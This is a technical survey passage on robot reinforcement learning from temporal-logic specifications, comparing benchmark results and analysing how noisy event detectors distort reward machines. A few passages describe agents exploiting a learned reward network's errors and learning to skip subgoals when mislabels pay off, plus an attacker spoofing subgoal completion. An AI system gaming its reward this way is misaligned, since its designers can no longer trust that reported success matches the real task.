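Suppose a task consists of n subgoals in a fixed order. For each subgoal i, let qᵢ be the lowest probability that the policy completes it without a violation, over all the situations in which the previous subgoal can end. The probability of completing the whole task is then at least

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

A task with ten subgoals succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time if every qᵢ is 0.99, but this guarantee falls to 60 per cent if every qᵢ is 0.95.

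The bound uses the worst situation that can arise, so average success on separately sampled subgoals is not enough to calculate it. In the building with locking doors, the robot may be able to reach the desk from almost everywhere, but its first subgoal can end in the wrong locked room. The probability of reaching the desk from there is 0, so the bound for the whole task is also 0.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that a skill machine completes its task and respects the constraints if the environment is deterministic and meets certain assumptions about what the agent can reach. It may not take the shortest route, however. They also prove that every task in their setting has an optimal skill machine, but the one derived automatically from the reward machine may not be optimal, so they improve it with ordinary reinforcement learning when speed matters.

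GenZ-LTL has no such guarantee. When it runs out of subgoals it reports failure, though Guo and colleagues note that a different sequence might still satisfy the specification. An agent that can restart in the same environment can try the other sequences one by one, but an agent that cannot restart has only one attempt. After a restart, a robot that had locked itself in the wrong room could choose the other room.

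## Measured performance on unseen specifications

Most of these methods have no guarantee for unseen specifications, so their performance has to be measured in experiments. The broadest comparison is SpecRLBench, which Guo and colleagues released in April 2026. Its first results cover five methods and come from five seeds with 100 runs each. LTL2Action gives the policy the remaining formula, RAD-embeddings gives it a vector computed from automata, DeepLTL gives it a list of subgoals, and GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL give it one subgoal at a time.

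The same four people wrote SpecRLBench and developed GenZ-LTL. The other large comparison is in the StructLTL paper, and Jackermeier and Abate worked on both StructLTL and DeepLTL. Each group therefore tested its own method against competing methods, so results on which the two groups agree deserve more trust.

### Formulas with more goals

For finite tasks, Guo and colleagues use five formulas from the training distribution and five from outside it. The tests take place on a grid of letters, in a plane with coloured zones, and around a robot arm with seven joints whose gripper must reach or avoid coloured regions in space. One formula from the training distribution is ¬(a ∨ b) U (c ∧ (¬(d ∨ e) U f)). The agent must reach c while avoiding a and b, then reach f while avoiding d and e. One from outside it is

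¬(c ∨ d) U (e ∧ (¬f U (g ∧ F(h ∧ (¬i U (j ∧ F k))))))

which requires five letters in order and forbids others along the way. The familiar formulas all have two or three goals, and the new ones all have five.

| Method | Letters: success | Letters: violation | Zones: success | Zones: violation | Arm: success | Arm: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.59 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.23 | 0.58 → 0.04 | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.37 → 0.00 | 0.13 → 0.53 |
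| GCRL-LTL | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.07 → 0.10 | 0.85 → 0.63 | 0.09 → 0.11 | 0.90 → 0.82 | 0.10 → 0.17 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.91 → 0.79 | 0.08 → 0.11 | 0.92 → 0.69 | 0.06 → 0.15 | 0.96 → 0.75 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| DeepLTL | 0.83 → 0.70 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.09 → 0.13 | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

In each cell, the first number is for familiar formulas and the second for new ones.

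On the arm, RAD-embeddings' success rate fell by 21 points but its violation rate rose by only one point, so nearly all the additional failures were runs that reached the time limit. In the letter grid, DeepLTL left 27 per cent of the new tasks unfinished without breaking a rule. Its successful runs took only 14 steps on average, out of 75 allowed, so in the unfinished runs the agent was probably stuck and not just slow. In earlier tests by GenZ-LTL's developers, DeepLTL completed more letter tasks, but also committed more violations, when it sampled its actions than when it always took the most likely one. The higher completion rate would fit an agent that otherwise walks in loops.

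The results of Jackermeier and colleagues provide a partial check on the SpecRLBench ranking. On the five finite tasks in their coloured-zone world that need little planning ahead, the average success rates were 0.59 for LTL2Action, 0.92 for DeepLTL and 0.96 for GenZ-LTL. The SpecRLBench rates on familiar zone formulas were 0.58, 0.84 and 0.98. The formulas and training budgets differ, but both sets of results rank the three methods in the same order, and neither relies on the developers of GenZ-LTL.

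### Separating length from novelty

An agent has more chances to fail on a task with five goals than on one with two or three, even if it has trained on both. By a rough calculation, this difference in length could explain all of the drop in DeepLTL's success rate on letter formulas, from 0.83 on familiar ones to the 0.70 that Guo and colleagues measured on new ones. The familiar formulas have 2.6 goals on average, and the new ones have five. If a policy completes every goal with the same probability q, whatever came before, its success rate should be q^2.6 on the familiar formulas and q⁵ on the new ones. A rate of 0.83 on the familiar formulas gives a q of 0.931, and 0.931⁵ is 0.70.

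| Method | Letters: expected, measured | Zones: expected, measured | Arm: expected, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.96 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| DeepLTL | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.72, 0.71 | 0.96, 0.95 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.59, 0.66 | 0.73, 0.63 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.83, 0.79 | 0.85, 0.69 | 0.92, 0.75 |
| LTL2Action | 0.36, 0.01 | 0.35, 0.04 | 0.15, 0.00 |

The performance of GenZ-LTL and DeepLTL drops about as much as expected from the additional goals alone. Both use software to break the formula into subgoals before the policy receives any input. RAD-embeddings and LTL2Action, whose networks must interpret a whole set of automata or a whole formula, do worse than expected in all three environments. GCRL-LTL also breaks tasks into goals, but it does better than expected in one environment and worse in another.

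The close match for DeepLTL may be partly luck, because each rate averages over only five formulas and some goals are harder than others. Even so, for the two methods with the closest match, a designer could have estimated the success rate on five-goal tasks from the rate on shorter ones, while the same estimate for LTL2Action would have been badly wrong.

A method's score on familiar formulas is a less reliable guide to its score on new ones if the reader doesn't know how the method works. Every score of 0.98 or more on familiar formulas came with a score of at least 0.94 on new ones, but scores between 0.90 and 0.96 came with scores from 0.69 to 0.82. On the arm, DeepLTL and RAD-embeddings were 2 points apart on familiar formulas and 20 points apart on new ones.

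"Familiar" and "new" also mean different things for different methods. GenZ-LTL trains on single subgoals, so a two-goal formula is longer than any of its training tasks, but each step of a five-goal formula is still familiar. For LTL2Action, a five-goal formula as a whole is an unfamiliar input.

### Why LTL2Action fails here

LTL2Action did much better in its developers' own tests than in SpecRLBench. After training on letter-grid chains of at most three stops, it succeeded in at least 98 per cent of runs on chains of six. In SpecRLBench it succeeded in 1 per cent of runs on tasks with five goals, so the number of goals cannot explain the failure.

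SpecRLBench's formulas differ in structure from those in LTL2Action's original training. LTL2Action's avoidance tasks all repeat one pattern: avoid one letter until reaching another, then avoid a third until reaching a fourth, and so on, with no letter appearing twice in a formula. Its ordering tasks use only "eventually", with nothing to avoid, and the original training never combined the two families in one formula. SpecRLBench's formulas combine "until" and "eventually", and often forbid two letters at once. A network that has learned to handle deeper versions of one pattern may not have learned what the operators mean in other arrangements.

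Guo and colleagues do not state which formulas they used to train LTL2Action. If they used its original formula generator, even the "familiar" formulas were outside its training range, which would help explain why it succeeded on only 59 per cent of them in the letter grid.

Experiments by Jackermeier and colleagues support this explanation. They trained LTL2Action on increasingly deep formulas of the pattern ¬a U ((b ∨ c) ∧ …). They found that it needed varied formulas from the start because it has to learn the operators from examples. It succeeded in 75 per cent of runs on a two-goal test formula that fits the pattern, but in only 51 per cent on a two-goal formula that ends with an "eventually". The second formula also forbids more colours at the start, but this seems to explain only part of the gap, since DeepLTL's success rate fell from 94 to 85 per cent on the same two formulas.

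Differences in training probably contributed too. The benchmark allows 15 million steps of experience, while the original experiments used 20 million. Guo and colleagues state that all the methods they compare receive +1 for reaching a subgoal and −1 for entering a forbidden region, but the original LTL2Action receives a reward only when the whole formula becomes true or false. LTL2Action's success rate of 0.37 on familiar arm formulas in the benchmark suggests that it had not even learned its training tasks well.

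In the zone world, LTL2Action trained agents on single chains of one or two stops, because the reward was too rare on longer chains, and did not test them on longer ones.

### Longer chains and additional alternatives

Researchers also test formulas that repeat a single pattern, to separate the effect of length from that of logical form. The GenZ-LTL paper uses two series of these formulas in the zone world, with the time limit doubled to 2,000 steps. In the first, agents must visit up to twelve colours in order. In the second, they must reach up to five colours in order while avoiding two others at each step. As the sequences grew longer, GenZ-LTL kept a high success rate and almost never violated a specification, while DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL got worse much faster.

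Much of this gap would appear even if long chains were no harder to interpret. DeepLTL's success rate on familiar zone formulas works out to about 0.935 per goal, and GenZ-LTL's to about 0.992. Over twelve goals, these rates compound to 0.45 and 0.91.

LTL2Action did better than DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL on the order-only chains, but worse than both on formulas that mix several operators. This agrees with the explanation above, since a chain of "eventually" operators is a very regular formula. In SpecRLBench's own letter-grid tests, however, the success of LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL fell steadily as order-only chains grew from two goals to ten.

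In a similar test, Jackermeier and colleagues trained StructLTL on lists of at most two subgoals and tested it on random nested "eventually" formulas up to twelve deep. Its success rates stayed high and exceeded those of the comparison methods. The tasks contain nothing to avoid, so the test measures whether the agent can handle long lists of subgoals and keep going until it completes them, but it doesn't measure safety.

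SpecRLBench also varies the number of alternatives at each step, for example by replacing "reach a" with "reach a or b". An extra alternative cannot make a task harder, because the agent can ignore it. Guo and colleagues nevertheless found that LTL2Action and DeepLTL tended to succeed less often with more alternatives, although their successful runs often became shorter. The drop in success must therefore come from how the agents handle the unfamiliar input.

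When tasks included more letters to avoid, success rates fell for all the methods, including GenZ-LTL, which kept the lowest violation rate. Successful agents also still took longer paths than the shortest ones the researchers calculated for the grid.

### Unseen conjunctions

None of these tests requires an agent to make several familiar propositions true at the same step. Jackermeier and colleagues tested this in their warehouse environment, which contains crates and vases. Subgoals combined at most two propositions in training, such as "crate and vase", and three in the test tasks. The table gives success rates over 10 seeds with 512 runs each. GenZ-LTL works here without merged sensor readings.

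| Task | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL, no merging | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry crate and vase into A | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Carry crate and vase into B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Carry crate and vase to the door | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Carry both into A, then put both down there | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Carry both into B, then put both down there | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Carry both to the door, then put both down there | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

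The fifth task also appears in the main experiment, where training included conjunctions of three, so the two results show how success on the same task changes when training leaves them out. DeepLTL's success fell from 0.58 to 0.11, that of GenZ-LTL without merging from 0.78 to 0.65, and StructLTL's from 0.97 to 0.89. Only DeepLTL's drop is large compared with the variation between seeds. StructLTL's average hardly changed, but its results became less consistent, as its 95 per cent interval widened from 0.94–0.99 to 0.73–0.98.

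The robots had already met this physical situation in training, since a robot that practises "crate and vase" will sometimes enter region A with both objects. But no training instruction asked for all three conditions together. This may explain why DeepLTL, which represents "crate and vase" as a set of possible situations, still completed the first three tasks fairly often. It almost always failed the last three, which also require a robot to put both objects down without leaving the area.

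StructLTL provides the most direct evidence that compositional descriptions help with new combinations, because its encoder builds the description of a conjunction from the descriptions of its parts. The evidence comes from six tasks in one simulated environment, and the same team designed the method, the environment and the test.

### Endless tasks

For endless tasks, Guo and colleagues report violation rates and the average number of visits to accepting states in runs without a violation. Their response tasks require a visit to one region after each visit to another, their recurrence tasks require the agent to keep returning to several regions, and their persistence tasks require it to reach one region and stay there. All of these tasks also permanently forbid certain regions. LTL2Action and RAD-embeddings do not support endless tasks.

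| Environment and task | GCRL-LTL: violation | DeepLTL: violation | GenZ-LTL: violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, response | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Letters, recurrence | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Zones, response | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Zones, recurrence | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Zones, persistence | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Arm, response | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arm, recurrence | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
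| Arm, persistence | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the high rates of GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL to how both handle avoidance. Each uses a threshold to decide when to treat a situation as dangerous, and the right threshold may differ between specifications. GenZ-LTL trains with avoidance as a separate constraint.

Violation rates also depend on how long the runs last. In earlier GenZ-LTL experiments, endless tasks in the zones ran for 10,000 steps, ten times the training limit, and the visit counts in SpecRLBench suggest runs of a similar length. If so, DeepLTL's violation rate of 0.32 on response tasks corresponds to about 4 per cent per 1,000 steps. On the familiar finite formulas in the same world, it committed violations in 9 per cent of runs, and its successful runs averaged only 273 steps. The endless tasks may therefore be no more dangerous per step, though the total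 risk still matters to an operator who leaves a robot on patrol.

A policy can also have a low violation rate and still fail the task. On the arm's persistence tasks, GenZ-LTL had no violations but averaged only one visit to an accepting state per run. In the zones, it averaged 8,042 visits on tasks of the same form. The arm evidently avoided the forbidden regions but did not stay in the region where it was supposed to settle.

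Two research groups report opposite rankings of DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL on tasks that require the agent to reach a region and stay there. SpecRLBench reports 8,042 visits for GenZ-LTL and 7,039 for DeepLTL on persistence tasks in the zones environment, with a spread of well over 1,000 across seeds for both. Jackermeier and colleagues tested "eventually stay in red forever" in runs of 1,000 steps, where DeepLTL averaged 563 visits, GenZ-LTL 412 and StructLTL 646. They included tasks that require staying in place when training DeepLTL and StructLTL, but trained GenZ-LTL only on reach-avoid subgoals.

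### Several robots

LTL formulas can also describe a task for a team, with separate propositions for each robot, such as "robot 0 is in blue". Guo and colleagues used policies trained with a single robot to control two robots in the zone world, with no further training. Software translated the team's formula into one automaton, chose the shortest path to success and gave each robot its part of the current subgoal. A central coordinator tracked progress, and the tests ignored collisions.

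| Team task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate task for each robot | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Both robots in given regions at the same time | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| A mixture of the two | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

These success rates are well below those for single robots. GenZ-LTL completes short tasks 98 per cent of the time with a single robot, so two independent robots with that success rate would both succeed in 96 per cent of runs. With GenZ-LTL, two robots succeeded in only 80 per cent of runs, and most of the failures were timeouts. One cause may be the choice of path, because the shortest path through a joint automaton favours steps on which both robots reach their targets at the same time, which the task does not require and is hard for the robots to coordinate.

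The policies have a more basic limitation on tasks that do require simultaneous arrival. One robot needs information about the other's progress and may have to wait for it to catch up, but the policies learned only to pursue their own targets. Guo and colleagues conclude that such specifications need communication between robots or policies designed for coordination. On endless team tasks, violation rates were 0.06–0.08 for GenZ-LTL, 0.25–0.27 for GCRL-LTL and 0.17–0.48 for DeepLTL.

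### Changed environments

SpecRLBench also tests familiar formulas with different robots, sensors and surroundings. Guo and colleagues found that success rates tended to fall and violation rates to rise when they replaced the point robot with a car or a four-legged robot, gave the agent a camera or a limited view, made the zones move, or applied the specification to the whole robot arm as well as its gripper.

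Most of these results concern how hard it is to learn a policy in each setting. The car and the walker, for example, need separate training because a policy that steers two wheels cannot control the joints of a four-legged body. The results therefore do not show whether a policy trained in one environment works in another, but they do show that high scores for a point robot with good distance sensors are weak evidence of how a more realistic machine will perform, even on the same specification.

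The GenZ-LTL experiments came closer to testing transfer. They varied the size of the zones and the number of zones of each colour. Larger or more numerous zones make a safe route harder to find, and all the methods did worse with them, but GenZ-LTL remained the most successful.

### Families of tasks that follow a rule

The tests so far draw new specifications from a broad range of formulas. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Subramanian, 2026) instead studies families of numbered tasks. All tasks in a family have the same logical form, but details such as the goal's location or the starting area change by a fixed rule from one task to the next. In the office, task 0 might be to deliver coffee to a desk one cell from the machine, task 1 to a desk two cells away, and so on up to task 20. The agent trains on a few of these tasks and must carry out the others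 with no further training.

Subramanian's specification language is related to LTL and resembles a small programming language. The coffee errand would be written roughly as "achieve coffee; achieve office", with the condition "ensuring no decoration" applied to the whole errand.

The approach assumes that if the tasks change systematically, the right policies will too. A policy is a neural network with a long list of numerical parameters. If πᵢ is the list for task i, a single formula produces the list for the next task:

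πᵢ₊₁ = κₘ ⊙ [πᵢ]^m + … + κ₁ ⊙ [πᵢ] + κ₀

The symbol ⊙ means that each parameter has its own coefficient, and the powers also apply to each parameter separately. Training has to find coefficients κ that make the resulting policies succeed on the training tasks. Applying the formula repeatedly, starting from the policy for task 0, then gives the policy for an unseen task.

Suppose one parameter should grow by 0.2 from each task to the next. With the coefficients κ₁ = 1 and κ₀ = 0.2, a parameter that starts at 1 reaches 5 by task 20. If training instead produces κ₁ = 1.01, the parameter reaches about 5.6, because the small error compounds at every step. Training tasks near the end of the family help to catch such errors. The training set usually includes both the first and last tasks, so most unseen tasks lie between training tasks.

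An earlier method, GenRL, learned the coefficients directly from rewards. It generated policies for all the training tasks, ran them, and adjusted the coefficients based on the combined result. Subramanian reports that this became unstable as the number of training tasks grew, because weak early policies gave noisy and conflicting signals. The newer version first trains a "teacher" policy for each training task and keeps neighbouring teachers' parameters close. It then fits the coefficients so that the generated policies choose the same actions as the teachers, using only states where a confidence model rates the teacher's choice as reliable.

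Subramanian's plan for a doctoral dissertation describes much better scaling and stronger zero-shot results on several benchmarks, but it gives no success rates, so the method cannot be compared with the others in this section. The task is also narrower than theirs, because tasks in a family differ in where things are but share the same logical form. A robot that has learned the coffee family would have no policy for "coffee and mail in either order".

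To examine generalisation beyond counting successes, the same project proposes a certificate, a learned function C(s, i) that measures how much remains to be done from state s in task i. It should be non-negative in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It should also fall as the agent progresses within a task and continue to fall from one task to the next.

Suppose a robot walks along a corridor, and each task takes it to the next of ten doors, five cells apart. The distance to the last door, set to −1 at any decorated cell, is a suitable certificate. If the robot starts circling in task 6, the value stops falling there, so a designer can tell the problem is within that task, not in the step from task 5 to task 6. Subramanian has so far used certificates to assess and compare trained policies, and plans to use violations of these conditions to correct the coefficients during training.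 The certificates come from example runs, so meeting the conditions on those runs does not prove that they hold in unvisited states.

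## Detecting the events that a specification mentions

Most of the tests described so far took place in simulators, where a program can compute exactly which propositions are true. A robot in a real office has to infer from a camera or another sensor whether it has reached the coffee machine. The reward machine or automaton receives only the resulting labels, so a guarantee about a formula applies to the trace of those labels, which may differ from what happened in the office.

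The detected and true traces of a run are the same when every label is correct, so the true success rate differs from the reported one by at most the probability that a run contains a wrong label. If the detector reports success in 98 per cent of runs, and 10 per cent of runs contain a wrong label, the true success rate is at least 88 per cent.

### One false report

Suppose a brown doormat lies at (4, 5) and the detector mistakes it for the coffee machine. The robot starts at (4, 6) without coffee and walks straight down to the office.

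| Move | Reported propositions | Machine state and reward | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6) to (4, 5) | {coffee} | u₁, 0 | u₀, 0 |
| (4, 5) to (4, 4) | {office} | t, 1 | u₀, 0 |

The robot earns the full reward for an empty-handed delivery. Correct labels after the first move don't help, because the machine has no transition from u₁ back to u₀.

Other errors have different consequences:

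| Error | Consequence | Can the robot recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee missed | The machine stays in u₀ | Yes, by entering the coffee cell again |
| Office reported too early, with coffee | The run ends with a reward of 1 before delivery | No |
| Decoration reported where there is none | The run ends as a failure | No |
| Decoration missed | The robot can break a vase and still earn 1 | No |

The effect on training depends on where the rewards come from. If the machine computes them from the reported labels, and the detector mislabels the doormat every time, the direct walk has a discounted return of 0.9 and the intended route 0.729 (with γ = 0.9). Training then teaches the robot to skip the coffee, and a better learning algorithm will learn this more reliably.

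If a person or a more reliable system supplies the true rewards during training, the robot gets no reward for the direct walk and can learn to avoid it. But a robot at (4, 5) in u₁ may or may not be carrying coffee, so position and reported machine state together are no longer Markovian, and Q-learning on these pairs loses its usual guarantee.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose the detector wrongly reports coffee on 1 per cent of steps, independently of earlier errors. The probability of at least one false report in 100 steps is

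1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If a detector has a 1 per cent chance of making a false report at each step, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report is 53 per cent over 75 steps and almost 100 per cent over 1,000. To keep that chance below 5 per cent over 100 steps, the detector can make a false report only about once in 2,000 steps on average.

A false report matters only if it triggers a transition from the current machine state. If a robot searches the building for 100 steps before it finds the coffee cell, a false coffee report at any of those steps could trigger the transition too early. A robot that enters the coffee cell on its first move avoids this risk. Detectors therefore need a lower rate of false reports when the waits between events are long.

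Rare events make the problem worse. Suppose the same detector recognises 99 per cent of real visits to the coffee machine, and the robot visits it on one step in a hundred. In 10,000 steps, the detector correctly reports 99 of the 100 real visits but also reports 99 false ones during the other 9,900 steps. Half of its coffee reports are therefore wrong, even though it is right on 99 per cent of steps.

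If errors are independent, a simple remedy is to have the robot wait in the cell and require two coffee reports in a row. The chance of two false reports in a row is 1 in 10,000 at any moment, or about 1 per cent over 100 steps. The remedy doesn't work for the doormat, because it looks the same in both images.

### Keeping a probability over machine states

An agent can keep a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) compare three ways of tracking the machine state with an imperfect detector. Their agents receive the true rewards during training but not afterwards, and they never receive the true labels.

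In one introductory example, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot. Some cells contain iron pyrite, which the robot cannot reliably tell from gold, so it has only a fixed estimate of each cell's chance of containing gold.

| Method | What the detector predicts | What the policy receives | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Which propositions are true | A single machine state | Often dug at a pyrite cell rated 0.6, then went to the depot |
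| Independent belief updating | A probability for each set of propositions | A probability for each machine state | Dug repeatedly in the same cell |
| Temporal dependency modelling | A probability for each machine state, given the whole history | The same probabilities | Dug in several different cells |

For a machine with two stages, the independent update changes the probability that the robot already has gold from b to b + (1 − b)p, where p is the detector's probability for the latest dig. If the robot keeps digging in a cell rated 0.3, its probability of having gold rises from 0 to 0.3, then to 0.51, and to 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs, which is 0.97 after ten. The update treats each dig as separate evidence, but the true probability stays at 0.3 because the cell either contains gold or doesn't.

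The third method avoids this by predicting the machine state directly from the history. In the mining example, it ignores repeated digs in the same cell. In the larger experiments, a recurrent network learned to make this prediction from 2,000 recorded runs of a random policy, annotated with the true labels and machine states.

Li and colleagues tested the methods on two image-based tasks, driving and kitchen cleaning, and on a simulated robot car that must touch a pillar of a named colour. Across 8 training runs per method, agents with temporal dependency modelling learned about as fast and ended about as well as agents with perfect labels. A recurrent agent without the reward machine made little progress on any task. The other two methods did well in some environments and badly in others.

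In the driving task, the car has only a forward-facing camera, so it cannot see the traffic light when it reverses into the junction. Agents with the naive method often reversed through red lights, which was faster but dangerous. In the kitchen task, agents with independent updating often stayed in the entrance hall. They could not see the kitchen from there, but each step added a little to their estimated probability that someone had already done the chores.

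These agents act as if they were exploiting the detector, but their training rewards were based on what really happened, not on the detector's output, so a false belief did not in itself earn them anything. More likely, the wrong machine state kept them from learning that an action led to a later penalty. An agent that also got its rewards from the detector would have a direct incentive to behave this way.

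Temporal dependency modelling is the most reliable of the three methods but the least compositional, because its predictor is trained on the states of one machine and can't be reused directly for unseen tasks. A detector for "red light" works with any specification that mentions red lights. To train a predictor for a new machine, a designer can run that machine over the old recorded labels, but this works only if the recordings contain enough examples of each transition.

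General-purpose models may make reusable detectors easier to build. In the driving task, GPT-4o judged the propositions from images and text descriptions nearly as effectively as a purpose-built network, without task-specific training. The test measured how well the two simpler methods tracked the machine state on recorded runs, and no agent trained with GPT-4o's judgments.

Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, also keeps a belief over machine states. It first uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely an event is given the sensor's output. With the numbers above, a coffee report gives the coffee event a probability of one half. The agent uses its belief over machine states to compute shaping rewards. In environments with discrete and continuous states, Prob-IRM did about as well as agents with handcrafted reward machines and better than a recurrent network. It did this while learning the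 machine itself from noisy traces, so noisy labels evidently don't necessarily prevent good performance.

### Learning the detector from rewards

All these methods start with a detector, or with labelled data for training one. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) describes a way to learn the detector from images and rewards alone, for one task at a time. A network assigns each image a probability for every proposition, and the machine's known rules turn these into probabilities for machine states:

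qₜ = Σⱼ pₜ(j) · qₜ₋₁ · Tⱼ

Here qₜ is the list of machine-state probabilities after step t, pₜ(j) is the network's probability for proposition j in image t, and Tⱼ is the table of transitions that j triggers. The result gives a predicted reward, which the learning algorithm compares with the actual one.

Suppose a run of the coffee errand has two images and earns a reward of 1. The network gives "coffee" a probability of 0.5 in the first image and "office" a probability of 0.6 in the second, so the predicted probability of a reward of 1 is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2, and training reduces it by raising both probabilities, without anyone having to label which image shows the coffee machine. If the run had earned nothing, training would lower both probabilities.

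Rewards do not always determine the labels. For the task "fetch coffee and mail, in either order", a network that consistently swaps the labels for coffee and mail still predicts every reward correctly. Researchers call such a solution a reasoning shortcut. Adding a second task that involves only coffee rules out this swap, so training on many tasks can help the detector as well as the policy.

Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) use this effect in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*. They train one detector and one policy together on 10,000 formulas. The policy follows LTL2Action, except that software progresses the formula using the detector's most likely proposition. To train the detector, they keep runs with a nonzero reward and runs where the formula became true or false but the reward was zero, because the detector must have made a mistake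 in the latter.

The table compares the learned detector with true labels in a grid world and a continuous world of coloured zones, both observed as images. Each cell gives the average total reward with the learned detector, then with true labels, over 5 seeds with 1,000 runs each.

| Environment and task | Training range | Longer chains | More parallel chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, ordering only | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.999, 0.999 | 1.000, 1.000 |
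| Grid, with something to avoid | 0.990, 0.992 | 0.767, 0.745 | 0.962, 0.964 |
| Zones, ordering only | 0.999, 0.999 | 0.991, 0.998 | 0.930, 0.983 |
| Zones, with something to avoid | −0.008, 0.002 | −0.207, −0.175 | −0.185, −0.152 |

In the grid, having to learn the detector was almost no disadvantage, and the detector became accurate within the first 5 per cent of the training time. The only other method for this setting, by Kuo and colleagues, uses networks structured to match the formula. It scored 0.430 on longer chains in the grid and close to zero on all the avoidance tasks there.

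A detector's overall accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of errors it makes. In the zones, the detector's accuracy on the ordering tasks passed 95 per cent but never reached 100. If 5 per cent of labels were independent false reports, 64 per cent of runs would contain at least one within 20 steps. Yet the agents completed 99.9 per cent of familiar tasks, so most of the errors must have been harmless. Pannacci and colleagues explain that it is hard to see whether the agent is close enough to a zone to count as inside, and an agent that gets the label a step too early usually enters the zone anyway.

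On the avoidance tasks in the zones, the detector also exceeded 95 per cent, but the policies failed even with true labels. Good detection is therefore necessary but not sufficient for following a specification.

This method still needs true rewards, so something must reliably judge whether each training run satisfied its formula. It also assumes that exactly one proposition is true at each step. A designer can treat each combination as a separate proposition, but the detector then has to learn "crate and vase" separately from "crate" and "vase". All the propositions in the tests concern the agent's location. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) extends the approach to cases where the machine's rules are also unknown.

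### Learning the detector from labelled runs

Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) train an agent without true rewards in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*. They first train a detector on recorded runs with a label for every step, then freeze it. For any new reward machine, the agent computes its own rewards from the detector's output and learns by trial and error. The agent also learns from the recordings to estimate how close it is to making each proposition true or false. It combines these estimates into shaping rewards, taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or".

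The tests of the method used an 8 × 8 grid of coloured shapes, with 5,000 recorded runs of a random policy, and a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes, with 350 recorded runs steered by a person. The person never deliberately handled more than one box in a run.

There was no comparison agent with a perfect detector, but the final scores use the true labels, and several tasks have a known maximum.

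| Task | Score | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Three coloured triangles in order | 1.00 | 1 |
| Three colours in order, avoiding triangles | 1.00 | 1 |
| All six objects, with rules about order | 0.94 | 1 |
| Show the green box, opening a drawer if necessary | 0.61 | 1 |

The arm also learned to pick up all three boxes one after another, although no recording showed that sequence. On the grid, the rewards agents computed for themselves were nearly identical to the true rewards. The lower score on the green box could come from the detector, the policy or both.

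In the same study, Li and colleagues also used the recordings to train a network that predicts the reward for each whole task directly, and even gave it the test tasks in advance. On the robot arm, agents trained with this network exploited its errors, earning high predicted rewards but almost none according to the true labels. With the event detector, higher perceived rewards came with higher true rewards on every task.

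The difference probably comes from the training examples. Many recordings show an open drawer or a lifted box, so the detector can learn to recognise these events well, and the reward machine supplies the rule for combining them. The other network had to judge entire tasks, which the recordings rarely or never showed completed. But an agent can still exploit an event detector if it makes a repeatable error that helps the agent, such as the one with the doormat. Training takes the agent to situations that are rare in the recordings, where such errors are most likely. Li and colleagues warn that wrong labels could still lead to harmful behaviour, and that an attacker could craft inputs that make the agent register a subgoal as complete.

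The symbolic reward machines of Krug and Neider remove the separate event detector, but sensor errors can still cause mistakes. For example, if a robot's position sensor is wrong, the machine may evaluate the condition "x = 3 and y = 6" incorrectly.

### Propositions absent from training

A perfect detector for a new event doesn't help a policy that cannot interpret the event's name. Many networks receive propositions as one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With three propositions, coffee is (1, 0, 0), mail is (0, 1, 0) and office is (0, 0, 1). Adding a printer requires a fourth position, whose weights were never trained. One-hot vectors also don't encode similarity, since any two are equally far apart. Learning a separate vector for each proposition has the same problem, because a new proposition's vector starts with arbitrary values.

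*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate names with predicates that take parameters. In one of its environments, a robot moves among coloured zones, and at(r, g, b) means that the robot is in a zone with that mixture of red, green and blue. One network computes each proposition's vector from the predicate and its parameter values, so a new shade of orange gets a vector close to those of similar shades. The method otherwise resembles StructLTL.

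The second environment is a grid with a radiation field. Its predicates are loc(x, y), which means reaching a cell, and rad(tol), which means exceeding a radiation threshold. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over six finite tasks in each environment, with 5 seeds and 512 runs per seed. LTL-GNN encodes Boolean formulas but, like DeepLTL, learns its vectors separately.

| Method and propositions | Coloured zones | Radiation grid |
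|---|---|---|
| DeepLTL, seen in training | 74 | 87 |
| LTL-GNN, seen in training | 71 | 93 |
| PlatoLTL, seen in training | 99 | 96 |
| PlatoLTL, unseen | 99 | 95 |

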